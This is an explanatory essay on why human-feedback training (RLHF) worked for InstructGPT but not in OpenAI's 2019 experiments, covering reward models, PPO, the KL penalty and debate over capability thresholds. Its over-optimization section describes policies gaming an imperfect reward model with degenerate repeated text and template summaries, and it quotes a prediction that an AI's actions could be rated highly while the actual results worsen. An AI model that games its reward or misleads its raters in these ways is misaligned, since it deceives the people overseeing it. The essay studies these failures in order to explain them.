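# Capability threshold or engineering: why training language models on human feedback began to work

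## How a language model is trained on human feedback

Human-feedback training fine-tunes a language model on people's judgments of which outputs are better. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI used to turn GPT-3, a model that only predicted text, into InstructGPT, the instruction-following assistant it described in 2022. OpenAI had tried nearly the same procedure on a much smaller model three years earlier, and *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon et al., 2019) described the results as mixed. The reason the later attempt went so much better is disputed. The method may have needed a more capable model, or the researchers may have got better at applying it. Either cause could have affected any part of the procedure, so this section describes the parts first.

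### From text predictor to imitator

A base model is a language model that has learned only to predict text. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). It writes by drawing one token according to these probabilities, adding it to the text and repeating. The probability of a whole output is the product of its token probabilities and is usually tiny.

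A base model has no particular tendency to do what a user asks. In the InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) gave the largest GPT-3 model a prompt in French asking for a short story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece. GPT-3 produced three more story assignments. This was a sensible prediction of how the text would continue, since a page with one writing assignment often has several. The researchers chose their prompts to illustrate the problem. They found that GPT-3 could perform tasks of this sort with more careful prompting, so its response doesn't show that it was unable to write the story.

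The usual first remedy is supervised fine-tuning. Paid labelers write good answers to a set of prompts, and further training makes the model more likely to produce those answers. InstructGPT used about 13,000 prompts, some from customers and some from the labelers themselves. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) pointed out that training a model to imitate examples treats inventing a fact the same as choosing a different synonym, because both depart from the example. The model also learns to copy the weak examples along with the strong ones.

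### Comparisons and the reward model

RLHF adds three steps. In the first, researchers collect comparisons by showing a labeler two or more outputs for the same prompt and asking which is better. Ziegler and colleagues had tried asking for ratings from 1 to 10, but good labelers used the scale differently from one another, and their scores drifted as the model's outputs changed. Ranking several outputs at once also produces many comparisons. The InstructGPT labelers, about 40 contractors, ranked between four and nine outputs at a time, so each ranking yielded between six and 36 comparisons.

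The second step is to fit a reward model, which predicts these judgments so that nobody has to ask a person about every output. Researchers take a language model, often the supervised one, and replace its last layer with one that produces a single number. They then adjust it to make the following loss small, on average, over all the comparisons:

loss = −log σ( r(x, better) − r(x, worse) )

Here x is the prompt, "better" and "worse" are the outputs the labeler preferred and rejected, and r is the reward model's score. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and log is the natural logarithm. The σ term is the probability the reward model assigns to the labeler's choice.

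Suppose the preferred output scores 1.5 and the rejected one 0.5. The difference is 1, σ(1) is 0.73, and the loss is −log 0.73, or about 0.31. If the scores were reversed, σ(−1) would be 0.27 and the loss 1.31. Training therefore pushes the scores apart in the direction the labelers chose, but disagreement among labelers limits how far. If 73 of 100 labelers prefer one output, the average loss is lowest when that output scores about 1 higher than the other, and a larger difference increases the loss. The loss depends only on the difference between scores, so adding 10 to every score doesn't change it.

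### Optimizing the policy

In the third step the language model itself, now called the policy, learns to produce outputs that score well. The quantity it maximizes is the score minus a penalty:

R(x,y) = r(x,y) − β log( π(y|x) / ρ(y|x) )

The policy in training is π, and π(y|x) is the probability that it produces the output y when given x. The model it started from is ρ, which stays frozen. The number β sets the strength of the penalty; Stiennon and colleagues used 0.05. Averaged over the policy's own outputs, the log term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, so the penalty is called the KL penalty.

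The value of β can determine which of two outputs the training favors. Suppose output A scores 2.0, and the policy has made it 10,000 times as probable as it was at the start. The natural log of 10,000 is 9.2, so with β at 0.05 the penalty is 0.46 and R is 1.54. Output B scores only 1.8, but its probability has only doubled, so its penalty is 0.03 and its R is 1.77, higher than A's. With β at 0.01, R is 1.91 for A and 1.79 for B, so the training favors A.

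There are far too many possible outputs to check them all for the highest R, so these projects use proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that works by trial and error. The policy writes answers to a batch of prompts, and the reward model scores them. Another network, the value function, estimates the expected reward. PPO raises the probability of choices that led to better results than expected and lowers the probability of the others. Then the policy writes a new batch of answers.

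PPO's distinguishing feature is a limit on how much the policy changes in each round. In *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) removed the incentive to move any choice's probability by more than a set fraction, typically 20%, before new samples come in. If a token starts the round with a probability of 0.10, raising it above 0.12 does not improve the training objective any further. They tested the rule on seven simulated robot tasks, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1. PPO averaged 0.82 with the limit and −0.39, worse than random, without it. Because the limit applies to each round separately, the policy can still move far from the starting model over many rounds. The KL penalty restrains that total distance.

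To measure whether this training helped, researchers mostly report a win rate, the share of prompts on which judges prefer one model's output to another's. Equally good models score 50%. In the summarization work of Stiennon and colleagues, one model had 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) and was trained on human feedback. Labelers preferred its summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times its size.

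A win rate is hard to interpret without knowing the opponent. The largest InstructGPT beat plain GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, but only 71% when Ouyang and colleagues gave GPT-3 some worked examples in its prompt. Correcting for length lowered the summarization models' win rates against the human-written summaries by about 5 percentage points. Ziegler and colleagues also warned that when the judges come from the same pool that supplied the training comparisons, a high win rate shows that the model has fitted those labelers, not necessarily that it does the task well.

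### Optimizing too hard

The KL penalty is needed because the reward model is an approximation fitted to a limited set of outputs. Ziegler and colleagues trained a policy without the penalty, using an automatic classifier of positive sentiment in place of human judges. The policy ended up producing nearly the same string for every prompt, a run of words like "These These These" and "easily easily easily", which the classifier rated 99.97% likely to be positive.

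The failure looks different with human comparisons but has the same cause. Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of policies with weaker and weaker penalties and asked labelers to judge the results. Quality rose at first, then fell, and eventually the reward model's scores became negatively correlated with human preferences. The most heavily optimized policy used one template for almost every summary, even for posts as unrelated as one about a broken fridge and one about gymnastics. In this template, somebody "stubbornly" does something, followed by three question marks and a misspelled plea for help.

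The name for this is over-optimization, and it is a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured it by letting a large reward model stand in for the human judges. They trained smaller reward models on its verdicts, optimized policies against the smaller ones, and tracked what the large one made of the outputs. Under reinforcement learning the true reward followed

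true reward ≈ d (a − b log d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and a and b are constants that depend on the reward model and its data. With invented values of a = 1 and b = 0.4, the true reward peaks near d = 4.5 and is back to zero by d = 12. Larger reward models and more comparisons both gave better true reward.

The fall is more likely to occur because a policy far from its starting point writes text unlike anything the labelers compared, and the scores for such text have little to do with quality. Random error in the scores can't easily account for the fall. If a score were true quality plus independent, well-behaved noise, selecting for high scores would still improve quality, though by less than the scores indicated.

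It is less clear whether the penalty is the right tool. In the experiments of Gao and colleagues, it did no better than stopping training early, although they suspected that this result was sensitive to their settings. The need for some limit on distance is less controversial. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, call such a limit the consensus recipe. They find that the distance a policy can usefully move grows only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million would roughly double that distance. Because the gain in quality grows with the square root of the distance, it would increase by a factor of about 1.4.

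### Where ability could matter, and where engineering could

The base model's ability matters first through the policy, because reinforcement learning can only reinforce what the policy produces. PPO has to find good answers by sampling, and Stiennon and colleagues sampled about a million outputs over a whole training run, spread across many prompts, so PPO may miss a very rare good answer. Such an answer could become common if training reached the policy that maximizes the penalized reward. In that policy, which Ziegler and colleagues give exactly, the probability of each output is proportional to ρ(y|x) × e^(r(x,y)/β). With β at 0.05, one extra point of reward multiplies an output's probability, relative to the others, by nearly 500 million.

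Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) demonstrate the restriction with a toy task in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*. They rewarded models only for producing one exact film quotation. A model that started with a 3.5% chance of producing it learned to do so after a long period without improvement, while a smaller model with a 0.5% chance never did. The researchers got the same result within a single model by training the quotation into or out of it.

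That looks like a threshold, though it depended on the all-or-nothing reward. When Clay and colleagues gave partial credit for near misses, models could learn behavior they had almost never shown before. A reward model also gives graded scores, so a policy that writes only bad summaries can still learn from the less bad ones. The figures of 3.5% and 0.5% therefore can't be applied to RLHF, but the dependence on the starting point probably carries over. *Primitives and Paths* (2026), a review of work on training for reasoning, concludes that the same later training can give different results depending on what the base model already makes available.

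The second place is the reward model, whose graded scores help a weak policy only if they correctly separate good outputs from bad ones. The reward model also starts as a language model, and one that can't track who did what to whom will not detect that a summary has swapped two people's roles.

Engineering matters in at least as many places. Researchers choose the labelers, write their instructions and check their work. They also decide how many comparisons to buy, and too few can make the project fail at any model size. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance, and larger reward models did not need many fewer comparisons to improve. Other results inside OpenAI contradicted the finding about larger models, so it may be specific to that set-up. Researchers also choose the algorithm. PPO now has alternatives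 such as direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on the comparisons without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning.

Training also requires tuning β, the learning rate and many details that seem minor. Stiennon and colleagues gave the value function its own network because sharing one with the policy could partly destroy the policy's language ability early in training. A bug in Ziegler and colleagues' code once flipped the sign of both the reward and the KL penalty, and after training overnight the model wrote fluent text of exactly the kind labelers had been told to rate lowest.

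The factors on these lists affect each other. Labelers compare outputs that the policy wrote, and Ziegler and colleagues found that even they had trouble judging consistently among several summaries that were each flawed in a different way. A weak model can therefore make the labels inconsistent, and what looks like careless labeling may partly be due to the model's lack of ability. A reward model fitted to careless labels will also make a capable policy look incapable.

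Between 2019 and 2022 nearly everything on both lists changed. OpenAI's policies grew from 774 million parameters to as many as 175 billion, and its researchers reorganized the labeling, gathered new data and revised the training. One explanation is that the growth was decisive because there is a capability threshold, a level of base-model ability below which human-feedback training gives little or no benefit however well people do it, and the 2019 model was below it. The other explanation is engineering investment, meaning work on labelers, data, algorithms and tuning that leaves the base model unchanged. If this is right, the 2019 model could have done far better with a more experienced team. InstructGPT's success fits both explanations because the projects that led to it changed the model and the methods together.

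## What a capability threshold would mean and what would show one

The claim that "the model had to be capable enough" can mean several things, and evidence for one may not be evidence for another. All of them concern the benefit of human-feedback training, meaning how much better a model is after the training than before it. This is different from the quality of the trained model, since a larger model may give better answers after training only because it gave better ones before.

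### Thresholds, gradual gains and interactions

The strongest claim is that there is a sharp threshold, with the benefit staying near zero until the base model reaches some level of ability and then rising. The usual vocabulary comes from Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022). *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models. The paper applies the same word to techniques that give no improvement, or do harm, until the model is large enough. One of its examples is a close relative of human-feedback training, in which researchers fine-tune a model on many tasks phrased as instructions. In the first experiments, this hurt models with 8 billion parameters or fewer and helped only from 68 billion upward.

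That threshold didn't last, because another group soon got similar behavior from an 11-billion-parameter model with a different architecture. Wei and colleagues also cite the smallest InstructGPT, with 1.3 billion parameters, as a case where better training made a small model competitive with much larger ones.

A formula for a threshold that moves in this way comes from Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*. They fine-tuned models at many stages of their original training on tasks such as school mathematics problems, and described the results as

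performance = A × max(E − L, 0) + B

Here L is the base model's pretraining loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, so a lower L means a better model. B is the score of a model that has learned nothing useful, E is the loss at which improvement begins, and A is the rate of improvement after that. Fine-tuning raised E, so improvement began with weaker models, and more fine-tuning examples raised E further.

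This was supervised fine-tuning on the task itself, so it is only an analogy for human feedback. But it separates the claim that the 2019 model was too weak for the methods of 2019 from the claim that it was too weak for any method. Only the second claim describes a capability threshold in the sense used here, because engineering investment could have overcome the first limitation.

A milder claim is that the benefit rises gradually with ability and has no particular starting point. The 2019 model would then have gained something from the training, and a slightly better model would have gained slightly more. Another claim is that engineering and ability interact, so that careful engineering adds more to a strong model than to a weak one. This could be true whether the benefit begins at a threshold or rises gradually.

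The benefit can also shrink as models improve. In *Does RLHF Scale?*, Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) trained policies of 9 billion to 200 billion parameters with the same method and 32-billion-parameter reward model. The average gain on three reasoning benchmarks fell from 4.4% for the smallest policy to 1.9% for the largest. They suspect that errors in the reward model limited the gains, though the larger policies may also have had less room to improve. Even the smallest policy had more than ten times as many parameters as the 2019 model, so a threshold could still exist at a smaller size.

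### Ability of what, and at what

A capability threshold has to be measured on some scale, and parameter count is a poor one. Wei and colleagues list 14 tasks on which Google's PaLM did better than chance with 62 billion parameters, while GPT-3 was near chance with 175 billion. Training compute is a poor scale for the same reason, since this PaLM model also used less compute than GPT-3. Better data may explain the difference.

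Pretraining loss is a better measure of ability than parameter count under controlled conditions. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained models of several sizes on the same text and found that models with equal loss performed alike on 12 benchmarks, whatever their size. But losses are comparable only between models that share their training text and tokenizer. Benchmark scores are more practical for comparing a model from 2019 with a recent one, and a small recent model can outscore a large old one. If such a small model responds well to human-feedback training, that counts against a threshold in parameters but provides little evidence about a threshold in ability.

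It also matters which component has to be capable. Ouyang and colleagues trained even their 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT policy against a reward model of only 6 billion parameters, so a reward model of that size was enough for InstructGPT's success, whatever size the policy had to be. An experiment that shrinks the policy and reward model together can't show which one failed. The people or models that compare outputs must also be capable, because their comparisons carry no useful information if they can't recognize the better output.

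The required level probably also depends on the task. To adopt a cheerful style, a model mostly has to favor certain sentences it can already write. A summarizer has to keep track of who did what, and an assistant that takes open instructions needs a wide range of skills. Du and colleagues found that performance on eight easier benchmarks improved smoothly from the start, while performance on four harder ones, made up of exam questions and mathematics problems, stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2. The 2019 model could have been good enough to learn a style but too weak to summarize.

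### Success by which standard

The least demanding standard for saying that the training works is that judges prefer the model after training. A stricter standard also requires no loss on ordinary benchmarks, which is called an alignment tax. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) found such a tax in smaller models but not in larger ones. The strictest standard is that the model be good enough to release as a product.

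A threshold can exist by one of these standards but not by another. Suppose judges prefer the trained version of a small, a medium and a large model 60%, 65% and 70% of the time, and training changes the models' benchmark accuracy by −6, −1 and +2 points. All three models benefit by win rate, but only the large one does if a loss of accuracy disqualifies a model. Now suppose customers will use an assistant only if at least 90% of its answers are acceptable, and the trained models reach 40%, 75% and 92%. Only the large model succeeds, even if training added 20 points to each model.

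The choice of cutoff can change results in real data too. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) compared the order in which different models learned a set of tasks. The average correlation between models was 0.86 when a task counted as learned at a fixed score of 0.5, and 0.53 when it counted as learned at half the model's own best score.

### When a pass mark creates a jump

Customers who insist on 90% are applying a pass mark, and a pass mark can make steady progress look sudden. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, made this case against many of the abilities that Wei and colleagues had called emergent. If a model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets all of an L-token answer right with probability p^L. For an answer of ten tokens:

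| Chance of getting each token right | Average number of wrong tokens | Chance that the whole answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 60% | 4 | 0.6% |
| 70% | 3 | 2.8% |
| 80% | 2 | 10.7% |
| 90% | 1 | 34.9% |

The number of wrong tokens falls by one at every step, while the last column barely changes at first and then rises steeply. The first model would probably score zero on a test of 100 questions.

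Schaeffer and colleagues checked this with arithmetic problems and the GPT-3 family. The jumps disappeared when they counted wrong tokens instead of fully correct answers. With larger test sets, even the small models were above chance on fully correct answers. In BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two measures, both of which give each answer either full credit or none. *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (2026) reports that eight of nine systems solved none of six problems and the ninth solved them all. It attributes the apparent jump to the fact that each problem required two correct numbers at once.

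Schaeffer and colleagues' argument doesn't explain every case, and they didn't claim that it did. Du and colleagues replaced exam accuracy with the probability the model gave to the right option, which varies continuously, and still found no improvement until the loss reached the same level. Snell and colleagues also used a continuous measure and saw improvement start late on two benchmarks. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of models, concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported cases but not all. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, think the dispute over curves is about the wrong question, because an abrupt curve is neither necessary nor sufficient for emergence. They would look for a compact mechanism inside the model that explains the new ability.

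A capability threshold for human-feedback training requires only a range of low ability where the benefit is negligible. Above that range, the benefit could rise gradually, without a jump. The metric dispute casts doubt on whether a measured benefit of zero is really zero. Schaeffer and colleagues knew of no study on whether human judgments have thresholds of their own, but even if they have none, win rates can make steady improvement look like a threshold. Under the formula used to train reward models, a model whose outputs score 5 points below its opponent's wins 0.7% of the time. It wins 5% of the time at 3 points below, 27% at 1 point below, and 73% at 1 point above. These are equal steps in quality, but someone who compared each model with the same strong opponent might think a threshold had been crossed near the end. Comparing each trained model with the same model before feedback training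 largely avoids this problem.

Chance can also produce false thresholds. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small models to add numbers, using hundreds of random seeds (the seed sets the initial weights and the order of the data), and tested them on longer numbers than any in the training data. At many sizes the runs split into a group that succeeded and a group that failed, and the split remained under a continuous measure. Larger models succeeded more often, so a researcher with one run per size could see a jump at almost any size. Models with a single layer never succeeded, however wide they were, so there was a real minimum, but it was well below the size at which most runs succeeded. A single failed run is therefore weak evidence that a model is too small.

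### Four experiments instead of two

The ideal test would train a weak and a strong base model on human feedback, each once with crude engineering and once with careful engineering, and measure the benefit in all four cases with the same prompts and judges. The invented figures below give the benefit as the percentage-point increase in the share of acceptable answers.

| If the truth is | Weak model, crude work | Weak model, careful work | Strong model, crude work | Strong model, careful work |
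|---|---|---|---|---|
| A threshold between the two models | 2 | 2 | 8 | 20 |
| Engineering alone | 2 | 20 | 2 | 20 |
| Two separate gains that add | 2 | 5 | 17 | 20 |
| Two factors that multiply | 2 | 5 | 8 | 20 |

The 2019 project and InstructGPT correspond roughly to the first and last columns of figures, where all four rows agree.

The most important test of a threshold combines a weak model with careful work. If the model benefited greatly, that would rule out any threshold above its level. A small benefit wouldn't prove that a threshold exists, because a better team might still succeed, but repeated failures by different teams would make a threshold more likely.

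A convincing version of the experiment would need more than four runs. Researchers would have to repeat each combination with several random seeds and retune the training for each model, since settings that work for a strong model may fail for a weak one. They would also need to test models of intermediate capability to tell a sharp threshold from a gradual rise.

All this takes a lot of compute, but there may be shortcuts. *Skaling* (2026), a study of ordinary pretraining, varied the amount of data only for small models and varied model size only with little data. A formula with an interaction term then predicted the remaining results as well as a standard formula fitted to the full grid of model sizes and data amounts, using as little as a tenth of the compute. But such a formula's predictions could fail if there were a threshold in the untested region, and whether there is a threshold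 is the question here.

### Why the credit can't be divided

Suppose the last row of the table is correct. The ability factor is 1 for the weak model and 4 for the strong one, and the engineering factor is 2 for crude work and 5 for careful work. The benefit is the product of the two factors. Going from the weak model and crude work to the strong model and careful work raises the benefit from 2 to 20, a gain of 18 points.

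If the better model is counted first, it adds 6 points (from 2 to 8) and the engineering then adds 12, so the model gets a third of the credit. If the engineering is counted first, it adds 3 points (from 2 to 5) and the model then adds 15, or five sixths of the total. The final score is 20 either way, so the model's share of the credit depends on the order of counting. Alone, the model would add 6 points and the engineering 3. The other 9 points appear only when both are present, so they can't be credited to either one alone.

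Averaging the two orders would give the model 58% of the credit, but that is a convention and doesn't establish the cause. One can still say that the better model multiplied the benefit by 4 and the better engineering multiplied it by 2.5. With a strict threshold, even these multipliers can't be defined, because the weak model's factor is zero and no multiplier turns zero into 20.

Experiments can test whether real factors multiply, but the result can be misleading. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *When Scaling Meets LLM Finetuning*, fine-tuned models of 1 billion to 16 billion parameters on example translations and summaries. On English–German translation, a formula that multiplied the effects of model size and fine-tuning data predicted held-out results slightly better than one that added them. But the formula multiplied their effects on the remaining error. Suppose a larger model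 halves the avoidable error and more data also halves it. An error of 1 then falls to 0.5 with either change and to 0.25 with both. The extra data removes 0.5 from the small model's error but only 0.25 from the large one's, so engineering helps the better model less even though the two factors multiply.

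## What the people who built it say held the method back

No project between 2019 and 2022 used both crude and careful training on both a weak and a strong model. But the people who ran those projects remember attempts that were never published, and they know why they made their choices. Most of them say that early models were too weak, though not all of them mean too weak for RLHF.

### "Not smart enough"

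Dario Amodei started a safety team at OpenAI and later co-founded Anthropic. In *Building Anthropic* (2024), a filmed conversation among the co-founders that Anthropic published, he says the "whole reason" for scaling up OpenAI's language models was that the existing ones "weren't smart enough to do RLHF on top of".

Amodei gave this explanation in 2019, before InstructGPT succeeded. He told the journalist Karen Hao, who was profiling OpenAI, that his team wanted a language model people could interact with and give feedback on, and that it had to be strong enough for "a meaningful conversation about human values and preferences". In her later book on the company, Hao describes GPT-1, the first model in the series, as too limited for this.

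That is good evidence of what Amodei believed, but he was describing an aim, not an experimental result. Discussing human values also takes a far more capable model than writing two summaries for a labeler to choose between. He doesn't say in either remark which model was the first to be smart enough. If he meant the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, the 2019 project already had one of the scaled-up models, and its mixed results need another explanation. If he meant GPT-3, the remark is consistent with a threshold above the 2019 model's ability. GPT-3 is slightly more likely, because he told Dwarkesh Patel in a 2023 interview that when he first saw it, he thought it had learned so much about language that adding reinforcement learning might be a better use of effort than more scaling.

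"Whole reason" is an exaggeration on either reading. Another co-founder immediately adds that the safety team also studied scaling to forecast AI progress, so that people would take safety seriously, and Amodei agrees. The slides for an April 2019 talk, *Safety at OpenAI* (Irving, 2019), support this. They list four safety subteams, including "Foresight", which worked on how neural networks scale. According to Hao, Amodei also came to see larger language models as perhaps the fastest path to artificial general intelligence, and he wanted GPT-3 to be as big as possible to increase OpenAI's lead.

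Amodei also has a stake in the answer. His website says he led the development of GPT-2 and GPT-3 and co-invented RLHF. If RLHF needed bigger models, then scaling was safety work, a welcome conclusion for someone critics accuse of speeding up a dangerous technology. Others in the conversation share the stake, since Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety* says that members of the founding team developed scaling laws and led the effort to train GPT-3. This doesn't make the claim false, and they may have bet on scaling because they had watched it work. But their agreement adds little evidence, because they worked together and drew on the same experience.

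### What OpenAI tried before 2019

*Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (Christiano, 2023) gives a more detailed history. Paul Christiano joined OpenAI full time in 2017 and worked on a first project that used human comparisons to train agents in video games and simulated robots. He calls the project surprisingly successful. He then planned to finish a version for language models in the first half of 2018.

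In mid-2017 Alec Radford, who later developed GPT-1, helped Christiano build a prototype. It used LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), which were common in language models before the transformer, which the GPT series uses. Christiano recalls that the prototype "didn't look promising enough to scale up".

The failed LSTM prototype Christiano describes is the closest any of these accounts comes to a test on a really weak model, but it is hard to interpret. He doesn't give the model's size, the task, the number of comparisons or what went wrong. The LSTM may have written so badly that comparing its outputs was of little use. But this was also a first try at a procedure with many parts, and it could have failed for reasons unrelated to the model. Even if the LSTM was too weak, its failure would only show that the threshold was somewhere above a 2017 language model, not whether the much better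 model used in the 2019 project was good enough.

Geoffrey Irving, who had also joined in 2017, started a larger team in 2018, and it completed the first language-model project in 2019. Christiano says the team had to build significant infrastructure because GPT-2 was still under development. He estimates that his original schedule was too optimistic by a factor of about 2.5. The delay is therefore consistent with both explanations, because the tools and a better model were developed during the same months.

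After Irving left for DeepMind, Christiano took over the team. He describes its next paper, the 2020 work on summarization, as "polishing the result" until it seemed ready for production. That wording suggests the obstacle was engineering, although the team was also using newer models by then.

InstructGPT's creators emphasize the model more. In Arize's *OpenAI on Reinforcement Learning With Human Feedback (RLHF)*, an interview with two of them, Long Ouyang says that the team had already tested the method in narrower domains. Some members thought of applying it to GPT-3 as soon as OpenAI began offering the model to the public. Ryan Lowe adds that Christiano wrote the original proposal. By their account, InstructGPT applied an existing method to a new and more general model. But the team also had a commercial reason to choose GPT-3, since customers were using it and finding it awkward, so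 the choice doesn't show that the method would have failed on an older model.

### The techniques that did need bigger models

Christiano and Irving saw RLHF as a first step toward methods for supervising AI systems whose work people can't easily check, such as debate and amplification. In debate, two models argue about the answer to a question and a person decides which one won. In amplification, a person judges a hard answer by breaking the question into smaller ones (decomposition) and getting a model's help with those.

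In a comment under his 2023 post, Christiano writes that most of this follow-up work didn't go well with GPT-3 and seems to have started working later. He had expected debate and decomposition to become interesting with models the size of Curie, a smaller GPT-3 model with probably about 7 billion parameters. He says he was off by about two orders of magnitude. If he meant parameters, the right size was around 700 billion, four times the size of the largest GPT-3.

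Christiano's comment is the most specific statement from any participant that a technique had to wait for larger models. It is also a concession. He offers it as the best argument that his early work had little impact, since people could have waited. But the comment is about the follow-ups. RLHF itself worked on GPT-3, and Christiano had thought it nearly ready for production before InstructGPT.

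Amodei similarly told Patel that the quality of the models limited early attempts at debate, because two models must argue coherently enough for a person to judge them. RLHF requires much less of a model, which only has to produce outputs that differ in quality. So debate could have a threshold above GPT-3 while RLHF had one far lower, or none. Christiano's comment is still a reason for caution about forecasts, since an expert who knew these models well misjudged the necessary size by a factor of 100.

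Irving's slides show what the team expected in 2019. He predicted "threshold behavior" for debate and amplification, depending on the ability of the human judge. With a weak judge, debate "gets nowhere or ends in disaster", but with a strong one it might align agents much more capable than the judge. Irving called this mostly an educated guess and noted that Christiano shared it. For ordinary human feedback, he predicted that once an AI system passed human level, people would rate its actions highly even as the actual results got worse.

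Three years later, Irving still hadn't built a full debate system. He told Filan in *Preparing for Debate AI with Geoffrey Irving* (2022) that there were still pieces to put together, such as a way for models to support their claims with quotations from sources. He didn't blame the models. He and Amodei explain the slow progress of the same idea differently, though both may be right.

### What labelers can do with a weak model

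Lowe gives a reason why RLHF might work badly with a weak model. If a model is terrible at summarizing, he told Arize, having labelers rank several "crappy summaries" is not very useful. It is better to start with supervised fine-tuning on good summaries that the labelers write themselves. He says that when to switch from examples to comparisons is an open question that has to be settled by experiment.

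So a weak model does make comparisons less useful, but the remedy is more labeler work on the same base model. In the same interview, Ouyang says that with newer models the team could sometimes skip the written examples, because a few examples in the prompt already produced acceptable answers. In that case a better base model replaced some of the engineering. If that is typical, written examples help a weak model more than a strong one, which contradicts the idea that careful work helps only once a model is capable.

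In a talk reported in *OpenAI's InstructGPT* (Andresen, 2022), Ouyang also argued that a company might do better to spend its money on human feedback than on computing power. His evidence was that the smallest InstructGPT followed prompts better than the largest GPT-3. The report appeared on a website run by Scale AI, which recruited some of the labelers, so the publisher had as much reason to praise labeling as Anthropic's founders had to praise scale. The result is still some evidence against the view that RLHF needed a very large model, because the smallest InstructGPT was less than twice the size of the 2019 model.

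Irving points to a problem with the labelers' task. He told Filan that OpenAI chose summarization because it seemed that a judge would need only the article and the summary, but he later concluded that this was wrong. The best summary may explain jargon that the article leaves undefined, and many summaries in one dataset include currency conversions that the writers had looked up elsewhere. A labeler who has only the article can't check such additions, which would make the comparisons less reliable whatever the size of the model.

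People outside the large laboratories had to infer all this from papers and their own attempts. One of them, Nathan Lambert, wrote in his newsletter Interconnects that RLHF "seems to need a very capable base model that can follow instructions" (*How RLHF actually works*, 2023). A model that follows instructions has usually been through some fine-tuning, so Lambert's "base model" is not a pure text predictor. Most of the faults he goes on to describe are in that fine-tuning, such as training on other chatbots' answers, which can teach a model to dodge questions.

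Lambert thought scale was important, and cited Anthropic's finding of large benefits up to about 50 billion parameters. But his best guess was that so few groups had released RLHF models because the reward model has to cover every kind of text the policy will be trained to write, and the training prompts have to match what the reward model covers. He called preference data the most central part of creating models that people love. He says a couple of people at well-known companies told him his account "checks out", which mildly supports the account as a whole but not any particular part of it.

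### A better assistant, or a bigger benefit

Some of the testimony is about the kind of assistant that stronger models made possible. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) wrote that researchers once had an excuse for not working directly on aligning general-purpose AI, because highly capable general systems "were not available for investigation". This is surely true of an assistant meant to help with any text-based task, but it concerns what researchers could study. The same paper cites the 2020 summarization work as a case where human feedback had already greatly improved a language model.

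Askell and colleagues did find that small models gained less from a simpler technique, a 4,600-word prompt made up of 14 invented conversations with a helpful assistant. They tested it on models with 13 million to 52 billion parameters. The prompt generally made small models worse at ordinary language and coding tasks, presumably because it confused them, while larger models did about as well with it as without. But a prompt doesn't change the model's parameters, and a small model that can't make use of a long prompt may still learn from thousands of comparisons.

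Jan Leike, who took over the OpenAI team from Christiano in 2021, made a similarly broad point to Rob Wiblin on the 80,000 Hours podcast. He said large language models have been good for alignment because they understand natural language and know so much about people.

In the discussion under his post, Christiano says the biggest problem with earlier chatbots was that the underlying models were far weaker than GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT. This is a point about chatbots more than about a capability threshold for RLHF, because he gives RLHF little of the credit. He thinks ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had trained it only to imitate good dialogs. He had seen side-by-side comparisons of two GPT-3.5 models, one trained with supervised fine-tuning and one with RLHF, and they suggested a real but modest difference.

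A critic in the same thread replied that RLHF was roughly the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. Christiano answered that the base model had improved significantly in between. If he is right, the assistant was good because its base model was capable, and other kinds of fine-tuning would also have produced a good assistant. It would still be unclear whether RLHF adds more to a strong model than to a weak one.

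Only John Schulman, the OpenAI co-founder who led the invention of PPO, addresses whether the work could have succeeded earlier. TeamDay's online profile *John Schulman* quotes him as saying that "with full hindsight" a few people could probably have reached the level of GPT-3.5 in 2018 or 2019. This is an expert's guess, and it suggests that the field lacked knowledge more than computing power or staff. But the people he imagines would know how to train a better base model as well as how to collect better comparisons, so it is unclear from his guess which kind of knowledge was missing. None of these witnesses describes going back to the 2019 model with the labelers and methods of 2022.

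## What changed between the 2019 experiments and InstructGPT

OpenAI described its path to InstructGPT in three papers. In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues trained GPT-2 to write in a chosen style and to summarize. In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues tried summarization again with newer models, and in 2022, Ouyang and colleagues trained GPT-3 to follow instructions of all kinds. The papers record details that nobody would reliably remember years later, but they allow only a rough before-and-after comparison, because the researchers wanted the method to work and changed several things at each step that they thought would help.

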